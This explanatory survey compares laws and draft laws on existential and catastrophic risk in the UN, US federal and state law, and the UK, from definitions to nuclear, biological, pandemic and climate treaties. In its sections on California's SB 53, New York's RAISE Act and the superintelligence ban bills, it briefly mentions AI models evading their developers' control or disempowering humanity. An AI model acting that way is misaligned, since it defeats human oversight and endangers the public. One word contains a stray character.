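# Laws and Draft Laws on Existential and Catastrophic Risk at the United Nations, in the United States and in the United Kingdom

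## What existential and catastrophic risks are, and what a law can do about them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or, in the wider sense that academics use, of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. One example is the impact of an asteroid ten kilometres across, about the size of the one that struck when the dinosaurs died out. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of events that would seriously harm or set back civilization worldwide without necessarily ending it. One example is a nuclear war whose smoke blocks sunlight for years and causes harvests to fail. Since about 2020, lawmakers at the United Nations, in the United States and in the United Kingdom have begun to write these ideas into declarations, bills and statutes.

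Each source of risk is a hazard. The main ones are asteroids and supervolcanoes, climate change, nuclear war, natural and engineered pandemics, and artificial intelligence (AI). The same hazard can cause a catastrophe short of extinction or extinction itself. In *Extinction of the human species*, the Cambridge researcher ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) cites one group of modellers who estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over five billion people, mostly through famine, and another group who expect less soot and milder effects. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

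### The academic concepts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), he defined it as a risk that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. The definition covers four kinds of outcome. Humanity may die out early. It may survive but stagnate permanently, for instance after a collapse from which it never recovers. It may reach "technological maturity", meaning close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature, but in an irreparably flawed form. Or it may reach maturity with good prospects and then permanently lose them.

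Bostrom groups these outcomes together because each would deprive humanity of most of its future. He draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far larger than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people think the opposite. His reason was that only theुसecond war prevents all the history that might have followed. Bostrom calculates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there will be 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) is then worth 10^8 (a hundred million) lives in expectation. This calculation assumes that lives add up and that a life counts the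 same whenever it occurs.

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential risk more briefly, as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He divides the possible catastrophes into extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization and an unrecoverable dystopia. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives examples of the last two, which some people would survive. A war or pandemic might leave a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilization never returning. An oppressive regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world.

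Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 6. His estimates for individual hazards were 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human goals, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. The law professor John Bliss warns in *Existential Advocacy* that such estimates are highly speculative and could be wrong by several orders of magnitude in either direction. Another philosopher, William MacAskill, has suggested a total risk below 1 percent.

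Global catastrophic risk has no agreed definition, and the thresholds that researchers propose differ widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions one of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of the death of 10% of the world's population, roughly 800 million people today. COVID-19 killed about one person in 500, according to the World Health Organization count that Bliss cites, which meets the lower threshold but is far below the higher one. Even the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed between 1% and 5% of the world's people, falls short of 10%.

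In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) raise a more basic objection to the wider sense of existential risk, arguing that it rests on contested values. Bostrom and Ord define the harm as a loss of future value or potential, so somebody has to decide which futures are valuable. Bostrom measures this by technological maturity. By that measure, if humanity lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress, it would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just as if a nuclear war had wiped it out. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would accept this. They trace the view to an unusual combination of beliefs: that humans should use technology to become something more than human, that the right act is the one that maximizes total well-being, and that the far future matters overwhelmingly.

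Ord's definition does not specify what humanity's "potential" is. He suggests that humanity first make itself safe and then work this out in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell whether humanity is safe without knowing what would count as a threat to its potential. They also find the definitions too vague for a second team to be able to repeat an assessment, since none specifies how drastic the loss must be, how likely it must be to be permanent, or how probable the event must be. They propose studying the risks of extinction and of global catastrophe separately from the ethical question of which futures are worth having.

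This objection is strong against counting stagnation as a catastrophe but weaker against counting permanent tyranny, which people of very different moral views would want to prevent. Greaves observes that even those who doubt that extinction would be very bad would probably count a totalitarian takeover of the world as an existential catastrophe. A narrower definition would not end the argument either, because some theories of population ethics give little weight to people who never come to exist. But vagueness is a problem for anyone drafting a law. Greaves points out that an observer shortly after a global takeover could not be certain that it was permanent. Officials would therefore struggle to apply a legal duty that depended on permanence, whereas a death toll is easier to apply. The difficulty of separating existential from merely catastrophic risks is also a reason for a law to cover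 both. Cremer and Kemp consider the line between them too hazy to rely on, because nobody can forecast which disasters would change humanity's long-term course.

### Six things a law can do

Lawmakers can define the risk. A definition alone does not require anyone to act, but it determines what every other clause that uses the term covers. If a law covers only extinction, an agency acting under it may ignore a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity.

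A law can order the government to assess existential and catastrophic risks. Such a provision usually names the officials responsible, the hazards they must consider and a deadline. Very unlikely events are hard to assess because, as Bostrom explains, the chance of a hidden flaw in the analysis may be much greater than the estimated probability of the event. If experts put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but one such analysis in a thousand contains a serious mistake, most of the risk lies in the possibility that the experts are wrong.

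Laws can require planning, so that ministries know beforehand how they would feed people, restore power or keep governing. Many governments already plan from a risk register, a published list of emergencies with estimates of their likelihood and impact. These plans help when there are survivors, but only prevention helps against extinction. Bliss notes that humanity cannot learn from a first failure to prevent it.

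Laws can give future generations, meaning people not yet born, a representative. These people cannot vote, sue or bargain, although they have the most to lose from extinction. A commissioner or a parliamentary committee can speak for them. How much this achieves depends on the office's powers, which may be limited to giving advice or may include investigating public bodies. Bliss discusses the further problem of how anyone can faithfully represent people who cannot be consulted.

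Laws can impose duties on those who create a risk. This suits hazards with an identifiable maker, such as a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens or a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general AI models), but not natural hazards such as asteroids.

Finally, lawmakers can prohibit an activity. The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty, already bans the development of biological weapons. A recent British example is the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. The bill's stated purpose is to prevent the development of such systems in the United Kingdom. It also adds powers to monitor and control, since a ban is of little use if nobody can detect a breach. A national ban applies only within that country, but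 Bliss writes that a catastrophe that begins in one jurisdiction would destroy humanity in all of them.

### How binding each kind of text is

A declaration of the UN General Assembly is soft law, so it sets out commitments but does not legally bind states. The Assembly's decisions carry political and moral weight because all 193 member states have a vote and none has a veto, according to the Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025). The Department of Justice Canada notes in its definitions that states do not sign or ratify declarations. The lack of obligation often comes from vague wording that lets governments reach consensus, but a precise recommendation can have an effect even without legal force, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's entry *Soft law*.

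A treaty, whether called a convention, a pact or a protocol, generally binds only the states that accept it. A declaration can lead to a treaty, though slowly. The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and governments meant to follow it quickly with a binding text. That took them almost two decades, according to the Asia Pacific Forum's *International Human Rights and the International Human Rights System*.

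A bill in the United States Congress has no legal force. To become a federal statute, it must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate in identical form. It then normally needs the president's signature, although two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Unfinished bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, and the present one ends on 3 January 2027. A statute is binding, but how it can be enforced depends on whom it binds. If Congress orders an agency to write a report, the agency must write it, but a private citizen would seldom have standing (the legal right to sue) if it didn't, because standing usually requires a concrete injury to the person suing. A statute that puts duties on companies can set fines for violations. State legislatures also pass statutes, which apply within the state and give way to conflicting federal law.

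In the United Kingdom, ministers introduce almost all the bills that become law. Members of either House who are not ministers can introduce private members' bills, but few of these become law. According to the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills*, members introduced 2,516 of them from 2010 to 2024, and 110 became law. Three-quarters of those 110 came from MPs who had won a place in the ballot for debating time at the start of a session, and only five began in the House of Lords.

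Most of the others fail for lack of time. The Commons normally sets aside thirteen Fridays a session for these bills, about 65 hours. Opponents can keep talking until the sitting ends, and supporters need 100 MPs present to force a vote, on a day when most members are in their constituencies. If a bill requires public spending, only the government can move the resolution that permits the spending. The Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019) concludes that a bill has no realistic chance of progress without government support.

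Bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule are even less likely to become law. An MP speaks for up to ten minutes in favour of bringing in a bill, one opponent may speak for the same time, and the House decides. If the MP succeeds, the bill has had its first reading, but it may have no published text. The MP hands the clerk a dummy copy, and the full text must be published before the bill can pass its second reading. Five bills introduced this way became law between 2010 and 2024. UK Parliament's *Private Members' Bill (under the Ten Minute Rule)* describes them as often a chance to voice an opinion rather than a serious attempt to legislate.

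Private members have nonetheless changed the law on major issues. In the 1960s, their bills suspended the death penalty and legalized abortion in Great Britain, and decriminalized homosexuality in England and Wales. In 2018, after a single MP blocked a private member's bill against "upskirting" (taking photographs under someone's clothing), the government introduced its own. So a bill that fails may still put pressure on ministers to act, which is often its sponsor's aim.

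An Act of Parliament is a bill that both Houses have approved and the monarch has assented to. Some Acts let a minister decide when they take effect, as UK Parliament's *What is an act of Parliament?* explains, so a provision can be on the statute book without being in force. A later Act can also repeal it.

### The principal texts by date

- 2016, United Nations: draft articles on the protection of persons in the event of disasters, from the International Law Commission; not a treaty.
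- 2021, United Kingdom: Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill, a private member's bill in the House of Lords; lapsed.
- 23 December 2022, United States: Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act; federal statute.
- 22 September 2024, United Nations: Pact for the Future, with the Declaration on Future Generations; soft law.
- 4 March 2025, United Kingdom: first reading of the private member's bill in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025); not enacted.
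- 29 September 2025, United States: Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act; Senate bill, not enacted.
- 29 September 2025, California: Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53); state statute, in force.
- December 2025, New York: Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act; state statute, in effect from 1 January 2027.
- 2025–2027 Congress, United States: bill to ban artificial superintelligence; not enacted.
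- 8 September 2026, United Kingdom: Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, a Ten Minute Rule motion on the UK Parliament (2026) agenda for that day; not enacted.

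## How bills and declarations define the risk

In December 2022, the United States Congress put a definition of existential risk into federal law. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, defines it as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Wider definitions also count outcomes that people survive, such as the "irreversible trajectories of human suffering" that Bliss includes. The narrow definition avoids the dispute that Cremer and Kemp raise over which futures are valuable, because identifying extinction doesn't require a theory of humanity's potential. But it also means that a permanent worldwide tyranny is not an existential risk under federal law.

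Congress also defined a much broader term, global catastrophic risk, as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. The Act sets no minimum death toll or amount of damage, so officials must judge what is significant. COVID-19 would arguably qualify, since it set back economies and schooling in almost every country, although it killed far fewer than the 10% of humanity that some researchers use as a threshold.

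A third term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", covers the hazards themselves. Congress gave examples: nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, impacts by asteroids or comets, abrupt climate change, and threats from emerging technologies, whether deliberate or accidental. The list is open, and the threats may be of "varying likelihood", so a hazard can qualify even if it is improbable. A threat must be able to cause either significant harm to human civilization or the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure, which American law defines as systems vital to the United States. A cyberattack that shut down the American power grid for months could therefore count as a "global" threat even if no other country lost power.

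The original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), did not include the infrastructure wording. When Senator Portman introduced it in June 2022, its definition of global catastrophic risk included events that would "destroy" civilization, and its definition of threats included those that could "lead to human extinction". Congress dropped both phrases before passing the Act. This probably changes little in law, since anything that destroys civilization also harms it, but the definition of "existential threats" oddly no longer mentions extinction.

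### More than fifty casualties: California and New York

State legislators in California and New York set a far lower bar for frontier AI developers. Their term is "catastrophic risk", and they define it in the same words, as one can see by comparing AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI laws, with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and it must meet all of these conditions:

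- A frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.
- The harm would be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
- The harm would arise from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model would give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

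A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A model trained with less is outside the definition, whatever harm it causes. Legislators in both states also excluded information publicly available in a similar form from other sources, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. In New York, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

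California's definition is in force. New York's is law but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used the term "critical harm", which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes as an event that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, or damages property worth $1 billion or more. The governor signed that bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the original article, so "critical harm" is no longer the test. A draft of California's SB 53 also had a higher threshold, of more than 100 people, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee.

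Fifty deaths is a small number by the standards of research on global catastrophes. A threshold of 10% of the world's population is 16 million times as high. The crash of one large airliner can kill more than 50 people, and an incident that seriously injured 51 and killed nobody would also meet the statutory threshold. The word "catastrophic" in these statutes therefore indicates little about scale, and the definition is narrowed mainly by the list of things the model must do for an incident to count.

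A low death threshold makes sense in a law about precautions because the same capability could lead to disasters of very different sizes. A model that can help a novice make a nerve agent might contribute to 60 deaths or to thousands, depending on who uses it and how effectively they release the agent. If legislators had set the threshold at a million deaths, a developer could have acknowledged the danger and still argued that no particular misuse would be large enough. But the definition puts a risk of 60 deaths in the same category as a risk of extinction, and a developer that has dealt with the smaller risk has not necessarily dealt with the larger one.

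The requirement that a risk be "foreseeable and material" may even cover a smaller disaster while excluding a larger one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that its model will cause human extinction. With about eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, far more than from an attack certain to kill 60 people. The developer could still argue that such a remote chance is not material. A court might answer that materiality depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability, but neither legislature gave a figure for either side to rely on.

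The single-incident condition also excludes some large harms. If a model gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people in separate conversations and 500 of them died, no single incident would pass the threshold. Legislators seem to have had sudden events in mind, such as an attack or an escape from control, and the definition fits them better than it fits gradual damage.

### Terms without a threshold

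Clause 16 of the UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* would have required the government to assess environmental risks, global risks, risks that may emerge or grow, and "high-impact, low-probability risks" over at least the next 25 years. Lord Bird introduced this version of the bill in July 2022, and it later lapsed. The clause does not specify how high the impact must be or how low the probability, so a minister could have chosen an asteroid, a solar storm or the failure of a large dam.

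Bird (2022), in *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes*, gives better preparedness for existential risk as an aim of the planned report, but explanatory notes are not part of a bill. A critique called *Concerns with the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* therefore argues that the bill should have named existential risks explicitly. It cites Wales, which already had a similar Act. In 2018 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge observed that global catastrophic and existential risks did not seem to be considered under the Welsh law. That is some evidence that officials given a general duty to think about the future will concentrate on more familiar problems. But Bird's phrase covers disasters that humanity would survive, which a clause confined to extinction would have missed.

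In the second paragraph of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future*, world leaders describe "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make", but the Pact does not define existential risk. The word "many" suggests that some of these risks are not caused by choices, so they may include natural hazards. It is less clear whose existence is at stake. Diplomats often call a danger existential when it threatens one country, as the governments of low-lying island states do with rising seas. A government could agree to the sentence with human extinction, the loss of its own territory, or just very serious trouble in mind.

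The sentence creates no duty, partly because it lacks a definition. It also appears in an introductory description of the world, before the 56 actions the leaders committed themselves to, and the Pact is soft law in any case. Clause 16 of the British bill is also vague, but it would have created a duty because it provided that the Secretary of State "must" publish the assessment. Its vagueness would have made that duty hard to enforce. A minister could have assessed one or two unlikely disasters and claimed to have complied, and a critic would have had no threshold for showing that a more important one was missing.

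When a statute does not define a word, courts usually start from its ordinary meaning. They consult dictionaries, and some American judges also search databases of everyday usage. If a legislature used "existential risk" in a binding duty without defining it, the public's understanding of the term could therefore decide a case. A judge might have to decide whether an ordinary speaker would apply it to a permanent dictatorship, or to the disappearance of one country. Under the American statute, a court would instead apply the definition Congress supplied.

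*The Psychology of Existential Risk* used an adaptation of Parfit's thought experiment to study 2,507 people in three samples, drawn from the British public, the American public and British students. Participants thought that humanity should prevent extinction, but they did not generally find it uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which people could recover. This is a finding about moral judgement, so courts cannot use it to decide what the legal terms mean. It is more relevant to legislators, because it suggests that many voters would see little reason to give extinction its own legal category.

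### Two definitions of superintelligence

The bills to ban artificial superintelligence define a kind of AI system, while the other texts define a harm or a risk. ControlAI drafted the British bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced as a private member's bill, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The British wording below comes from ControlAI's draft, and Parliament's eventual text could differ. The American wording comes from *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar.

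| | British draft (ControlAI) | American bill (Sanders and Casar) |
|---|---|---|
| Ability that makes a system superintelligent | It can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" state authorities, and so seriously damage national security | It can "match or exceed" human cognitive abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or it can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity" |
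| Whose power is at stake | The United Kingdom's armed forces, government, intelligence services and police | Humanity's, with the overthrow or undermining of the US government as an example |
| Role of general intelligence | None | Sufficient by itself under the human-level test |
| Abilities not yet shown | Included, if the system has them | Included under the human-level test, if someone could easily modify the system to show them |

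The British definition does not mention intelligence. A program that could only disable military and police communications might qualify, although few people would call it superintelligent. A system far better than any scientist at chemistry would not qualify unless it could also defeat or get around the authorities. This definition has the advantage of tying the ban to the danger that ControlAI fears, but it is hard to apply before a disaster because investigators would have to establish, without a real attempt, that a system could overcome the state.

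ControlAI's list of authorities is ambiguous because it joins the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police with "and". A defendant could argue that a system must be able to overcome all four, while a prosecutor could argue that one is enough because the list only explains who the authorities are. The second reading would cover many more systems, particularly because a system need only "circumvent" an authority, not defeat it. The requirement of serious damage to national security would still exclude a tool that only helped burglars avoid the police.

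Sanders and Casar's human-level test is much broader than most definitions of superintelligence, because a system only has to match human abilities, not exceed them. The summary does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, or how many tasks count as a "broad range". A court could plausibly find that today's leading models already meet the test, in which case the bill would ban existing products too. The sponsors may want a ban this wide, but companies would struggle to know whether they were breaking the law.

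Sanders and Casar's disempowerment test is closer to the British approach. The main difference is that ControlAI's version concerns the security of one country, whereas theirs refers to humanity. But the summary treats undermining the US government as one way of disempowering humanity, so in practice an American court might also look mainly at the threat to its own state.

### Four events compared

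Four events show how much these definitions differ: an AI-assisted attack that kills 60 people, a pandemic that kills a billion, a permanent worldwide dictatorship established without mass death, and extinction by asteroid. The table shows whether each definition covers the risk of each event, or the AI system behind it.

| Text and status | Attack, 60 deaths | Pandemic, a billion deaths | Permanent world dictatorship | Extinction by asteroid |
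|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act (in force) | No, unless critical infrastructure fails | Yes, as a global catastrophic risk | Not as an existential risk; arguably as a global catastrophic risk | Yes, as an existential risk |
| California SB 53 (in force) and New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Yes, if a frontier model acts in one of the listed ways | Only if a frontier model contributes in one of those ways | No, unless one incident also passes the threshold for casualties or damage | No, because no AI model is involved |
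| UK Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill (lapsed) | Possibly, as a risk that may grow | Yes, as a global risk | Possibly, as a global risk | Yes, as high-impact and low-probability |
| UN Pact for the Future (soft law) | Unlikely on any reading | Probably, as a catastrophic risk | Unclear, as the term is undefined | Probably, as an existential risk |
| British superintelligence draft (not enacted) | Only if the AI could overcome state authorities | Only if such an AI is involved | Yes, if such an AI is involved | No |
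| American superintelligence bill (not enacted) | Only if the AI meets the human-level or disempowerment test | Only if such an AI is involved | Yes, if such an AI is involved | No |

Whether an attack is covered depends as much on its method as on its death toll. Suppose a group releases a nerve agent in a railway station after a frontier model has given it expert-level help with the chemistry. A foreseeable and material risk of this is a catastrophic risk in California, and will be in New York from January. If the group found equivalent instructions in a textbook, the exclusion for public information applies. If it used the model to plan an attack with guns or ordinary explosives, the definition does not cover the attack, because the help did not concern a listed weapon and people directed the events. The definition also does not cover a hacker who closely supervises the model while using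 it to shut down a hospital's equipment. If any of these attacks had killed 60 people and injured few others, it would have fallen below the threshold of 100 casualties in the earlier drafts.

A pandemic that killed a billion people, about one person in eight, would be a global catastrophe by almost any standard. Congress named severe pandemics among its examples, and the federal definition applies whether the virus is natural or engineered. The state laws cover the risk if a frontier model helped to create or release the virus, but they put it in the same category as the attack that killed 60. They don't cover a natural virus or one that scientists engineer without AI.

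The asteroid fits the federal definition of existential risk exactly, and it is close to a textbook case of Bird's "high-impact, low-probability" phrase.

A permanent dictatorship is the hardest case to classify. If it came about without mass death, it would fall outside Congress's definition of existential risk, and only the vaguer wording about harming or setting back civilization could cover it. That wording applies equally whether the setback lasts ten years or forever. None of the other definitions requires the harm to be permanent either. This makes them easier to apply, but it also means that permanence, which alarms philosophers most, has no separate legal weight.

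The two superintelligence bills come closest to covering such a takeover because they concern the loss of human control over government, but they depend on how powerful the AI is. A human regime that took over the world with ordinary surveillance software and drones might never build a system that met ControlAI's definition or the American disempowerment test. The state definitions would cover the takeover only if a single incident caused enough injury or damage, and they expressly exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity.

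## What existing treaties and statutes cover, hazard by hazard

Governments were making laws about catastrophic hazards long before the term "existential risk" came into use. The preamble of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, opened for signature in 1968, refers to "the devastation that would be visited upon all mankind by a nuclear war". Most of these laws deal with a single hazard, and they differ greatly in what they require and in whether anyone checks compliance.

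In a survey of the position around 2019, *Existential risks to humanity should concern international policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) found 97 mentions of existential risks in the UN Digital Library, of which 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war. They concluded that the UN was neglecting AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanoes. But their count measures the words UN documents use more than the work the UN does, because diplomats can negotiate about carbon emissions for years without calling them an existential risk.

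In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Rhodes and Kemp (2024) mapped the treaties, international organizations and expert networks that dealt with each of eight hazards as of 2019, and judged what these covered and omitted. They did the same for inequality and ecological collapse, which they treat as underlying drivers of risk. They found plenty of law on nuclear weapons, climate change and disease, often without effective enforcement, and very little on the other hazards. They also found that no central body had the power to coordinate responses or look for new risks. The mapping is representative rather than exhaustive, and the size of each gap is their own judgement.

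### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that these states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. If the agency finds a breach, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

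Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges all parties, including the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. It sets no deadline, and each of the five can veto Security Council action to enforce it. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, therefore filed cases against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court. Only the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, so only those three cases went ahead. The Court dismissed them in 2016, finding that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them.

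The International Court of Justice has not settled whether using nuclear weapons is always illegal. In a 1996 advisory opinion, it could not decide whether a state may use them in extreme self-defence, when its own survival is at stake. It left that question open even for a war large enough to threaten everyone else's survival.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, is much stricter, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Its parties may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Unusually, it also requires each party to help people under its jurisdiction who were harmed by nuclear use or testing, and to take steps to clean up contaminated land.

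Until it expired in February 2026, the New START treaty limited the United States and Russia, which have the two largest nuclear arsenals, to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It also provided for inspections, but these stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The expiry left the two countries without a bilateral limit on strategic weapons for the first time in decades. In a February podcast episode, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By August there was still no replacement. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Russia had offered to keep the limits for a time, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China.

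On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985. Their statement contains no steps towards limits on arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and no timetable for the dialogue (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000 (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). However, Xi left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first.

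The loss of New START affects the likelihood of a catastrophe more than its possible size. Rhodes and Kemp judged in 2019, when the treaty was still in force, that the arsenals were too large to rule out a "nuclear winter" with worldwide crop failures. But each side knew what the other had from inspections and agreed limits, which reduced the temptation to plan for the worst case. Neither government now has a right to inspect the other's strategic weapons.

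### Biological weapons and made-to-order DNA

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The ban applies to any biological agent in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, rather than to a fixed list, so it covers new viruses without amendment. Nearly every state has joined.

The convention has no verification regime. The Soviet Union was one of its sponsors and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Negotiations on inspections collapsed in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft. The convention's support unit had three staff in 2019, according to Rhodes and Kemp, while the body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention had around 500, an annual budget of about €70 million and a system of inspections. Biology is also harder to inspect, because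 the same laboratory and equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. A state that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can block action.

Individuals face tougher rules than states do. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all states to stop terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Under national statutes, offenders can be imprisoned for life in both the United States and the United Kingdom. These laws can deter people who fear prison, but they do little to prevent accidents. The Biological Weapons Convention also allows scientists to make a virus more transmissible for peaceful purposes, even though its escape could start a pandemic.

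Companies that make DNA to order could provide an earlier check. A customer submits a genetic sequence online and receives the DNA by post. The company can compare the order with the sequences of known pathogens and ask who the customer is, but most countries have no law requiring these checks. The United States adopted a framework in 2024 under which federally funded researchers were to buy only from companies that screen, but it did not cover other customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. British screening guidance from October 2024 is voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. If only one country required screening, customers there could still look for a company abroad that doesn't screen.

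### Pandemics

The main binding rules on natural outbreaks are the International Health Regulations, which almost all states have accepted. A government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. It must also maintain basic capacities for detecting and containing disease. Many governments have failed to meet these obligations, and they face no fines for it. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, cited by Rhodes and Kemp, found that no country was fully prepared for an epidemic or pandemic, months before COVID-19 began.

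Governments responded to COVID-19 by negotiating a treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. It requires each party to make plans for preventing pandemics and watching for them. The plans must cover the spread of disease from animals to people, early detection, and laboratory safety and security (WHO, 2025). Parties must also strengthen their health systems, including for recovery after a pandemic. Many of these duties are "subject to the availability of resources", so a poor country can comply while doing very little, and a rich country can also cite a tight budget to justify doing less.

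Enforcement is deliberately weak. Parties will report on their own progress, and a future committee may make recommendations, but it must be "non-adversarial" and "non-punitive". Disputes between states can go to arbitration only if both agree. The Agreement expressly denies WHO any power to order lockdowns, vaccination or travel bans. This clause addresses a common fear about the treaty, and fewer governments might have accepted the text without it. It also means that nobody could compel a government under the Agreement to contain an outbreak that threatened the rest of the world.

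None of this is in force. The Agreement opens for signature only after the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens, and it takes effect 30 days after the 60th ratification. Under the annex, countries that find dangerous viruses would quickly share samples and genetic sequences with countries that make vaccines, and would get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments in return.

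The World Health Assembly had asked negotiators to finish by its meeting in May 2026, but they are now aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). In September 2026 they still disagreed about basic matters, including how to define "pathogen with pandemic potential" and whether the definition should leave out influenza viruses, as Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. A separate declaration on pandemics, which would be soft law, seemed likely in September to win the General Assembly's approval in December 2026, according to Fletcher's *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval* (2026).

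### Climate change

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each party must prepare a plan for limiting its emissions and submit a new one every five years. The aim is to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Governments report on their emissions and progress, and experts review the reports. But the Agreement does not oblige governments to achieve the targets they set, and the committee that oversees compliance cannot penalise them. The United States left for the second time in January 2026.

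Rhodes and Kemp also criticize climate law for focusing on average outcomes. They cite one set of projections that ranges from 2.0°C to 4.9°C of warming by 2100. Warming near the top of that range would be far more dangerous and might push natural systems past tipping points, beyond which a change such as the loss of an ice sheet continues by itself. The climate treaties have no emergency procedure for an approaching tipping point and no plan for recovering from a climate catastrophe. A government can meet its procedural duties every five years while the chance of extreme warming grows.

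The ICJ has since interpreted these duties more strictly. In a unanimous advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, requested by the General Assembly, it found that governments have only limited discretion over what they put in their plans. Each plan must reflect the state's highest possible ambition and, together with the others, be capable of meeting the 1.5°C goal. The state must then make serious efforts to carry it out.

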